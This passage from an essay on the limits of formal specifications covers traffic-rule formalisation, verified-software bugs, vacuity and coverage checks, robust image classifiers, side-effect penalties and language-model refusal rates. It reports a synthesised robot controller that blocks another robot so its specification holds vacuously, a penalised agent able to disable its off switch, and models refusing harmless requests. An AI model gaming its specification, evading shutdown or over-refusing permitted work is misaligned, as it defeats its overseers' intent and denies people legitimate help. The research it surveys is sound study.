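The wording of the law does not settle which row applies. In the English version that Esterle and colleagues quote, a driver must be able to pull up even if the vehicle ahead "suddenly slows down or stops", which might include the last row. Another translation covers only a vehicle that is suddenly braked, which would exclude that row. Esterle and colleagues also point out that the maximum braking is not clearly defined and may change with the road surface. If both cars can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the safe distance is 77.5 metres. They assumed a reaction time of one second, which raises the original 46 metres to 61, and they attribute their higher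 violation counts than an earlier study's to including reaction time.

The formula can also miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping points. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a safe distance of 21.25 metres. But the cars are closest after 3.5 seconds, when both are still moving at 6 m/s, and by then the rear car has gained 23.5 metres. At the formula's distance it would already have hit the front car, even though its calculated stopping point does not pass the other's. Proof is a good way to catch errors of this kind, and Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had already applied a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to the safe-distance condition.

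A proof cannot determine the right braking figure. A cautious choice also causes problems in heavy traffic, where other drivers will move into a 71-metre gap. Each time one does, the car has to slow down to restore its distance, and its passengers may well call its driving erratic.

### Keeping the word "generally"

The German distance rule applies only "generally". Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe how they handled this word in a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). Instead of drawing one sharp boundary, they wrote two conditions, which in simplified form are:

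- Compliance is certain if every vehicle that follows another outside a convoy keeps enough distance.
- Violation is certain if some vehicle follows another outside a convoy, is travelling faster than 10 m/s and does not keep enough distance.

A car travelling at 6 m/s, three metres behind the next car as a queue starts to move, meets neither condition, so a person has to judge it. This method preserves the borderline cases of a vague word and marks where they lie, but it handles unstated exceptions less well. A car being towed on a rope at 15 m/s would count as a certain violation until somebody added towing to the list.

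Westhofen and colleagues identified more than 160 German rules as relevant to motorway driving. They formalised 111 of these, and most of the rest were definitions. They completed about 69 of the 111, or 62 per cent. The other 38 per cent each contained at least one term without a complete definition. Fewer than 60 of the project's 600 or more terms lacked one, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. The team concluded that a machine's interpretation of the rules cannot agree perfectly with a lawyer's, so they aimed for a system that never classifies a drive as lawful when a lawyer would not.

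Even the terms they treated as settled can mean different things to different people. An engineer might train a car's vision system on vehicles with wheels and tyres, while the lawyer's "vehicle" includes rail vehicles, and the car would then keep too little distance from a tram. A formula about pedestrians can also be no more exact than the labels used to train the detector. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify, and cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time.

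Researchers have nonetheless used formal road rules to check a car's planned manoeuvres. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model proposes a ranked list of manoeuvres, such as slowing down while keeping to the lane. The system turns each proposal into a temporal-logic formula, adds formal traffic rules and calculates which positions the car could reach while obeying them all. It discards any manoeuvre that leaves no such position. If none remains, it uses a prepared fallback plan, such as a safe stop. The guarantee depends on an environment assumption, namely that the system predicts other road users accurately. The formal rules also cover only part of the law. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that encoding a whole traffic code is arduous and that researchers often begin with a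 subset, such as motorway driving.

### Verified software that failed outside its specification

Software is a cleaner test of formal methods than traffic, because programmers can often agree on what a program should do. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program specifies. An undated University of Washington research proposal reports that studies had found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers, but no test case that made CompCert produce wrong code. CompCert's developers had an agreed account of correct behaviour to work from, which Dodds's company never found for PDF.

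Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network that can lose or delay messages, have a more mixed record. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give.

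*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the study's finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim", a layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the verified rules by which the computers coordinate, so the proofs had apparently worked.

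According to University of Washington lecture slides, it took about 30,000 lines to prove that the computers in Verdi never disagree about the commands they carry out. The proof did not cover the shim, the proof checker, the programming language or the operating system, though the result depended on all of them.

A specification can also guarantee too little. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, uses the example of whether a system guarantees to carry out a request at most once. Suppose a customer's computer asks a bank to transfer £50, the confirmation gets lost and the computer asks again. If the specification requires only a correct reply to every request, a program that transfers the money twice may satisfy it.

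Verified systems are hard to compare with others. Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems they studied with the known bugs in unverified distributed systems. Jones (2017), replying in the same thread, objects that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. Nobody in the study built the same system with and without verification. Publication also distorts the record, because researchers are more likely to write a paper about a flaw in a verified system than about ten years of uneventful running. The sixteen bugs found in three systems therefore show that such failures occur, but do not give a failure rate for verified software.

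The Wi-Fi flaw that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced in 2017 is an especially clear case of a missing property. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange a series of messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had published proofs that the handshake keeps the key secret and that each side confirms the identity of the other. Both properties held, and the flaw did not contradict either. But the encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same key with the same packet number twice, and a device that installed its key again would restart the numbering. The proofs did not consider when, or how often, a device installs the key. The missing property was roughly

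□ (install key k → X □ ¬ install key k)

or in words: once a device has installed a key, it never installs that key again. The formula is short and contains no vague terms. The difficulty was to think of asking for it.

A proved property can also guarantee less than readers assume. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, describe an airlock with the condition that its two doors are never open together. They use the B method, which requires such a condition to hold before and after each operation, but not during it. A program could therefore open both doors during an operation and lock one before it ends, and its proof would still succeed. Someone who assumes the condition holds at every moment would wrongly consider the airlock safe.

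### Vacuous satisfaction and inconsistent rules

Consider the formula

□ (pedestrian at the crossing → ◇ car stops)

Suppose a mistake in the model of the street prevents a pedestrian from ever appearing at the crossing. The formula then holds for every car, including one without brakes. To detect this, engineers can replace "car stops" with an impossible condition and run the check again. If the formula still holds, the first result did not depend on the car stopping. They can also have the tool generate a run in which a pedestrian appears and the car stops, and inspect it.

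Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa developed automatic checks of this kind in the 1990s. They reported that about 20 per cent of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Without the check, each of those passes would have counted as a success. The figures come from one laboratory's work on hardware and may not apply elsewhere, but they reflect ordinary industrial practice by experts.

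The same mistake can make a whole system useless. Jaeger and Hardin recall a well-known textbook specification of a database of people, in which every new person must have a father and a mother already in the database. The database starts empty, so nobody can ever be added.

Rules that contradict each other have a similar effect. Suppose one rule requires a car behind a cyclist to cross the centre line to pass her, and another requires it to stay on its own side. A car can satisfy both only by never coming up behind a cyclist. If the contradiction is unconditional, no behaviour satisfies the specification, and in logic every statement follows from it. Jaeger and Hardin give an example in which a number must equal both 0 and 1, and most tools for the B method would report the specification as "100% proven". An attempt to build the system would reveal the error, but some security standards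 require only the specification. Engineers who keep tightening a set of rules therefore need to check that some behaviour still satisfies them, because a successful proof does not show this.

### Coverage: have engineers written enough properties?

A vacuity check does not reveal a missing rule. The slowly weaving car, for example, satisfies a limit on acceleration non-vacuously. Coverage measures address this problem, and Hana Chockler, Orna Kupferman, Moshe Vardi and others developed versions for verification around 2000. The basic idea is to change the machine slightly and check whether any property then fails.

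Suppose engineers have proved that a car stops at red lights and never exceeds its acceleration limit. They make 50 small changes to the controller, one at a time, and repeat the proofs after each. A proof fails when they delay the brakes at a red light, but every proof still succeeds when they make the car weave slowly within its lane, so the specification doesn't govern where in its lane the car drives. If 35 of the 50 changes cause a proof to fail, coverage by this measure is 70 per cent.

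Coverage measures reveal neglected parts of an existing machine, but not what its model leaves out. If the model contains no bicycles, a specification can reach 100 per cent coverage without any rules about them. High coverage is not always desirable either, since some of the changes may be harmless. Jaeger and Hardin consider a specification that fixes every output, leaving the programmer no freedom, and judge it impractical for their purposes. For a car, it would also be far too restrictive.

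They are equally wary of specifications that leave whole situations open. In one of their examples, a specification for reading files doesn't cover requests for files that do not exist, so a program may respond to such a request in any way, even by storing a secret where an outsider can read it. They recommend specifying what the system does in every case, even if it does nothing.

### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

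In the examples so far, a person writes the program and someone else checks it. In reactive synthesis, a tool constructs the controller directly from the formula. It treats the problem as a game against the environment and looks for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Few controllers can succeed against every possible environment, so, as *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) explains, engineers usually write

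assumption → guarantee

and the controller owes the guarantee only if the environment meets the assumption. The formula also holds, vacuously, whenever the assumption is false.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, illustrate what can follow with two robots in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. The controlled robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again. The other robot is assumed to visit the lower left and upper right corners again and again, which ensures that it never blocks the middle for good. The specification is

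(□◇ other robot at lower left ∧ □◇ other robot at upper right) → (□◇ robot at upper left ∧ □◇ robot at lower right)

A sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has passed through the middle and then cross. Slugs, a standard tool, found a different one. The controlled robot waits until the other has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, which makes the assumption false and the formula true. If the other robot does not move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead. In both cases it stops doing the job people wanted, although the proof that it meets its specification is sound.

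The tool uses no training or reward. It searches for a strategy that makes the formula true, and blocking the other robot does that. Majumdar and colleagues tried five sizes of maze, and the standard algorithm produced a blocking strategy in all of them. They then let the other robot move two steps at a time and jump over the controlled one, which made blocking impossible. The same algorithm then produced strategies that completed the task. The table gives the number of states in each strategy, a rough measure of its complexity.

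| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Repaired algorithm | Standard algorithm, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10, blocks | 46 | 35 |
| 3 × 10 | 34, blocks | 1,401 | 1,119 |
| 3 × 20 | 64, blocks | 5,799 | 3,926 |
| 25 × 2 | 94, blocks | 2,144 | 744 |
| 63 × 2 | 397, blocks | 14,259 | 4,938 |

The repaired algorithm adds a requirement that the controller be "non-conflicting", which means that whatever has happened so far, the other robot must still have some way to meet its assumption. No condition on single runs can express this, because it concerns what the other robot could have done as well as what it did. On the 3 by 20 maze, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds and the repaired one took 201, though in theory the two scale equally well with the number of states.

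The requirement still leaves a gap, because the other robot may have a route open to it but not one it can use. Majumdar and colleagues imagine that the other robot has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. The controlled robot might leave only the direct route open, and the other would then be stuck. So the new requirement makes its own assumption, that the environment is flexible enough to take whatever route is left open.

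Engineers are often tempted to add assumptions to a specification. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that first attempts at a specification are often impossible to satisfy, frequently because they assume too little about the environment. Their algorithm finds a way for the environment to defeat the controller and proposes assumptions that rule it out. But each added assumption also permits more behaviours, because the controller has to meet its guarantee in fewer situations. If engineers assume that a junction always clears eventually, the car can also satisfy its specification by stopping in the middle of the junction and making the assumption false.

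Researchers have recognised the problem for years. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) set out four goals for a controller. It should fulfil its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying when success is not certain, and allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions. Traditional synthesis, they write, achieves only the first. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015), the controller uses the most cooperative behaviour available and falls back to less cooperative behaviour only when it must. Designers can also check a specification before they build anything, using methods from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) that compute the positions from which a system could falsify its safety assumptions and find assumptions that serve no purpose.

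### Specifications written by language models

Kleppmann's hope that machines will soon write most proofs leaves people to state the properties, and many researchers would like to automate that step as well. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, collect success rates from earlier work, mostly with language models:

| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
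| Turning Bosch's automotive requirements into formal specifications | 71% converted |
| Writing specifications for benchmark programs | 279 of 384 programs (73%) |
| Writing assertions for hardware designs | 89% correct |
| Writing helper assertions for programs in the Dafny language | over 50% |
| Translating English into temporal logic | 94.4% accurate |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which tool is best. Beg and colleagues report from the literature that models do better on assertions, which state a single fact about one place in a program, than on full contracts, which say what a whole component requires and delivers. Generated contracts for Java programs often failed verification even when they looked sensible. Some of the results are also dated, because they come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced.

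A success rate may also hide the faults that matter most here. A tool that revises a specification until a verifier accepts it can succeed by weakening the specification. For Smith's factoring program, "the output is a pair of numbers" is easy to verify and almost worthless. A rule that applies only when the input is both odd and even would also pass vacuously, because no input is both. Weakness, vacuity and unfaithfulness to the original requirement therefore need separate tests. Researchers can measure faithfulness by comparing a model's formula with an expert's, but only where an expert has already written one. None of the rates in the table measures how many of the accepted specifications would let a seriously faulty program through.

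That missing figure matters for proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which would rely on formal specifications of what a system may do to the world. The older techniques could supply part of it. Engineers can run vacuity checks on a model's formulas as they do on their own, and can insert faults into a program to see whether the model's specification catches them. Neither check shows whether the model's specification expresses the intended requirement. In the experiments by Beg and colleagues, at least one author with expertise in formal methods read every specification the model wrote to check that it matched the intended behaviour and left nothing out.

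## Experiments in which tightening one property of a trained model worsened another

Unlike a program, a trained model contains no list of rules that engineers can read, so researchers find out what a stricter specification does by training a model on it and measuring the result. Smoothness penalties made some controllers worse at their tasks, and researchers have found similar effects in image classifiers, simulated robots and language models.

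### Image classifiers that ignore real changes

A driverless car would behave erratically if its camera software read the same sign as "stop" in one frame and "50" in the next. Neural networks are prone to such errors, because an alteration too faint for people to notice can change the label that a network gives to an image. Researchers responded by asking for local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x, with limit ε, if

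f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A larger ε makes the requirement stricter.

People want a classifier's label to change when the object in the picture changes, and only then. The formula covers only the second condition. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier giving every image the same label is perfectly robust. They also describe a less extreme case, a classifier that turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the image. This makes it very robust to small changes, but a "1" and a "4" that look quite different to a person can become identical once the faint strokes disappear.

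In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why no choice of ε solves the problem. Take an image of a 3, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into another digit, say a 5. Pixel distance does not match human judgement, so another image that people still read as a 3 may lie further away than ε*. If ε is smaller than ε*, the requirement does not cover that second 3, and the classifier may misread it. If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier must still answer "3" when the image has become a 5.

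A better measure of distance would remove the conflict. A measure is aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images of the same digit are closer to it than any image of a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned measure, one can store a single example of each digit and label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example, so anyone who could write the exact specification could already solve the task. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can build an aligned measure by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they do not.

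The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For each of 100 test images, a program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the test image towards that training image as far as the limit, ε, allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images, which were mixed with unaltered ones. With ε at 0.4, at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automatic alterations and 44 of the 50 made by hand.

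A mathematical proof guaranteed that one of the classifiers would label at least 87 per cent of the test images correctly, however anyone altered them within a limit of 0.4. Yet it agreed with people on only 63 per cent of the automatically altered images (the paper's introduction gives 60) and 12 per cent of those altered by hand, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is valid, but it treats the original image's label as the correct one, and the alterations had changed the digit.

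A limit of 0.4 allows a black background to brighten to 0.4 and a white stroke to fade to 0.6, which is enough to add a faint stroke and nearly erase an existing one. At 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so a classifier robust at that limit on every image would have to give them all the same label.

Other defences showed the same pattern. The table uses a limit of 0.3. The middle column gives the share of images each classifier still labelled correctly when a program searched for the alteration most likely to fool it. The last column covers only alterations that people judged to have changed the digit.

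| Classifier | Kept the right label under attack | Agreed with people when the digit had changed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| ABS, a published defence | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS, a version that works with black and white pixels | 77% | 0% |
| Training against alterations of up to 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The last column is based on few images, because at this limit 70 per cent of people agreed on a new digit for only 21 of the 100 automatic alterations. But Tramèr and colleagues got a similar result in a separate test, where they trained a series of classifiers with rising limits. The higher the limit, the less often the classifier detected that a digit had changed.

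An over-robust classifier can still score well on ordinary MNIST tests because the digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Few images are borderline enough to expose the classifier's mistakes, and crude clues work. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after alterations of 0.4, though people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, robust classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained for large limits still did worse than a classifier with no defence.

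When the perturbation limit ε is larger than the change needed to turn one digit into another, a robust classifier must mislabel one of the two images, because it gives both the same label. People can ignore faint noise and still notice when a 3 becomes a 5, so the two abilities are compatible. The conflict comes from using pixel distance as a proxy for what people see. Classifiers trained for very small limits also missed more changed digits than undefended ones. A limit of 0.1 does not require a classifier to ignore a change of 0.3, so these extra errors must have come from what the networks learned while being trained to meet the limit.

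Later work has extended the 2020 result beyond digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. Its best classifier mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images, but people judged that 727 of those no longer showed the original object clearly enough to count as valid. The benchmark had therefore counted errors on objects that people could not see either, and excluding those images raises the classifier's score from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. Limits on pixel distance can also exclude images that people still recognise. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), people correctly labelled 94 per cent of 50 images that a program had altered by much more than the usual limits allow.

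Research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence about how robust training affects a network's internals. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that image changes that left a robust network's response the same were on average easier to interpret than those that did so for a standard network. The difference was smaller when standard networks were used to judge interpretability. These results are consistent with Tramèr and colleagues, who studied the final label and note that earlier work had also found better internal representations in robust networks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a new trade-off in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision. Robust training made these maps steadier when the researchers added noise to the image, but it could also make them fluctuate when the network's output had hardly changed. An engineer who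 used such maps to explain a car's decisions might therefore get more erratic explanations even if the decisions became steadier.

### Penalties for side effects

A robot with the task of crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase if the vase is in the way and the reward does not mention it. Since nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, researchers have looked for a general penalty on disturbing the surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's reward at each step as

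r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state that the designer compares s with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer must choose both the baseline and the deviation measure, and Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show what goes wrong with the obvious choices.

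The most obvious baseline for the penalty is the robot's starting state. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The robot can reach its goal square equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. But the penalty counts eaten sushi as an irreversible change from the starting state, even though the robot would not have caused it, so the robot takes the dish off the belt.

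A different baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case, so the robot leaves it alone. In a second world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the robot is rewarded for lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and the robot is penalized for it at every step. The robot therefore collects the reward for saving the vase and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

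Without any penalty, the robot averaged 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. With a penalty that used the wrong baseline, it scored 0, because the penalty caused the interference it was meant to prevent.

Krakovna and colleagues adopted a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares the present state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing at its last step only. The robot is penalized only once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Because some effects are delayed, as when a vase breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, the method also projects both states forward with the robot idle and compares the two futures.

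The choice of measure matters as well. A simple one is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. But once it has broken one vase it can't get back, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing. In a third world, the robot must push a box aside to reach its goal. Either direction is irreversible, but one leaves the box stuck in a corner for good. The simple measure gave both the maximum penalty, and the robot took the shorter route and jammed the box. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

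d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the robot can reach state x from s. Suppose a world has 100 states, all equally easy to reach. If pushing the box to the right puts 5 of them out of reach and pushing it into the corner puts 40 out of reach, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.40, so the robot has a reason to push it to the right. The table shows how relative reachability performed with each baseline, in the version where states that take longer to reach count for less.

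| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Robot takes the customer's sushi | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |
| Doing nothing from the beginning | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase, then breaks it | Avoids the corner |
| Doing nothing at the last step | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |

In these worlds, the trade-off between doing the task and leaving the world alone therefore came from a poor formalisation, and a better one achieved both aims. For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the robot. This makes the failures more convincing, because the bad baselines failed at every weight tried. But the success is limited, because a designer in the real world would have no such score, and because the robot had a perfect model of what would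 happen if it did nothing.

The revised baseline also has a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. Whenever the car does nothing, it crashes. Spilling coffee over the passengers is no worse than a crash, so the penalty ignores it. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone who knows what driving is would have to specify it, and the aim was to avoid writing a separate rule for every task.

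In another experiment, the robot could disable its own off switch. With the second baseline, some measures that counted only losses of reachability let it do so, while measures that counted every change did not. But counting every change also discourages the robot from making improvements people would welcome.

Later researchers have mostly kept this framework and repaired parts of it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the same reasons. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related measure, which penalises changes in the robot's ability to pursue a range of other goals. It replaces the fixed weight β with one that adjusts during use, with a guarantee on how often violations occur, but it does not address the choice of baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement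 Learning* (2026) penalises harm relative to a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy, so someone still has to decide what counts as normal.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these measures protect the agent's own options. A robot with a key can lock a door without losing any options, even though a person without a key may lose many. The paper proposes limiting harm to the person first and letting the robot pursue its task only within that limit.

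### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers train language models not to help people do harm, and for years they did this mainly by rewarding refusals. A model trained this way may refuse to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to watch for, because the question resembles one a thief might ask. Researchers call this over-refusal, a case of over-restriction.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured how often 32 models refused harmful and harmless requests. To create the harmless ones, they had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then removed any that three other models voted harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Newer models usually refused fewer harmless requests than their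 predecessors, though later versions of GPT-3.5 achieved this partly by becoming less safe.

Two years later, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relation. Across 21 models whose weights are public, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers was −0.03. A real trade-off would make it clearly negative. Some of their results on the OR-Bench requests show why it did not:

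| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

DeepSeek and Llama fit the idea of a trade-off. Qwen does well on both measures, and Airavata does badly on both.

The two studies can both be right, because they define safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted a model as safe when it refused a harmful request, so they correlated one kind of refusal with another, and a model that refuses readily will score high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless reply to a harmful request as safe. Their measure is closer to what people want but harder to apply, since the two language models they used as judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful. The two studies also tested different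 models, and neither correlation shows what happens when a developer trains a particular model to be stricter.

*OPIUM* (2026) describes a crude way to make a model more cautious by adding a fixed "refusal" signal to its internal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the success rate of harmful requests from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but it also cut the rate of full answers to harmless requests from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent. When the researchers optimised the signal for both aims, the rates were 27.5 and 61.3 per cent. Both are better than the original model's, but each improvement amounts to only 16 requests out of about 320, and the optimised signal lost most of the crude signal's gain in safety.

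The choice of training method can matter even more. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two methods that made a model about equally resistant to harmful requests. The original model refused 53 per cent of 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking requests; one method raised this to 66 per cent and the other to 99 per cent. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models over-refuse markedly after safety training, and its proposed method does not remove the problem in every setting.

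*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports a much smaller rise in refusals, from 1.3 to 1.9 per cent on 913 such requests. But it counted a reply as a refusal only if the opening resembled a stock phrase. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a similar method can be unreliable. Matching opening phrases gave a refusal rate of 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 32.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini, compared with 11.5 and 20.9 per cent according to judges. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered.

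Models sometimes refuse prompts because of their wording rather than any danger. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the ground that the reply might be discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, while Airavata gave harmful answers to 9 per cent of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities. A single average safety score would hide both the needless refusals and the harmful answers.

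### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a change to the specification itself. Its earlier training had taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how fragile this was with an example in which two users asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one, although the answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

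The new training scores the reply instead of the request. One model rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another rates its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is

h × s

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. A rule that rewarded only correct refusals would not have trained the model to give the general explanation.

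Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 real requests on sensitive subjects. The new training made replies safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same for plainly innocent and plainly malicious requests. Helpfulness rose in all three groups. OpenAI had also changed its policy on illegal activity from forbidding any reply that gave advice to forbidding replies that would materially help someone do harm. Replies can look safer when graders apply a more permissive policy, so the human reviewers, who did not see the policy, are a useful check. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's replies safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's, and found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other's in 30 per cent.

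GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained in the new way, also did better than o3 on both measures, but the two models differ in many other respects. OpenAI was testing its own products. Part of the gain in helpfulness also comes from the scoring method. The automatic grader's scale defined a flat refusal as the lowest mark, so a model that offers alternatives to a malicious user scores higher whether or not anyone benefits.

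The product also leaves some room for trading safety against helpfulness. A reply that slightly oversteps the policy, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, earns 0.63, more than the fully safe reply in the example above. This may help explain why the new model in the controlled pair did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly less serious ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

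Refusal rates in 2026 vary enormously with the subject:

| Requests | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 prompts from real conversations | Beam | 2.3% |
| | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.7% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.3% |
| Screening 100 benign biological sequences | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% |
| Simulating text-based environments | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% |
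| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 64% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 80% |

The first group comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. Beam also complied less often with harmless requests on subjects close to its safety rules, so a low average refusal rate over ordinary conversations can hide a high rate for people who work in sensitive fields. The second group comes from *BioFirewall* (2026), where the task was to screen sequences for danger, so refusing was unhelpful even when a sequence was dangerous. Opus 4.8 distinguished dangerous sequences from benign ones better than Sonnet 5 did, refusing more of the sequences that stood in for toxins (71 against 57 out of 100) and fewer of the benign ones.

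In the third group, from *GlobeBench* (2026), the newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused far less than Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. The test did not measure harmful answers, so it cannot show whether the drop in refusals made the models less safe.

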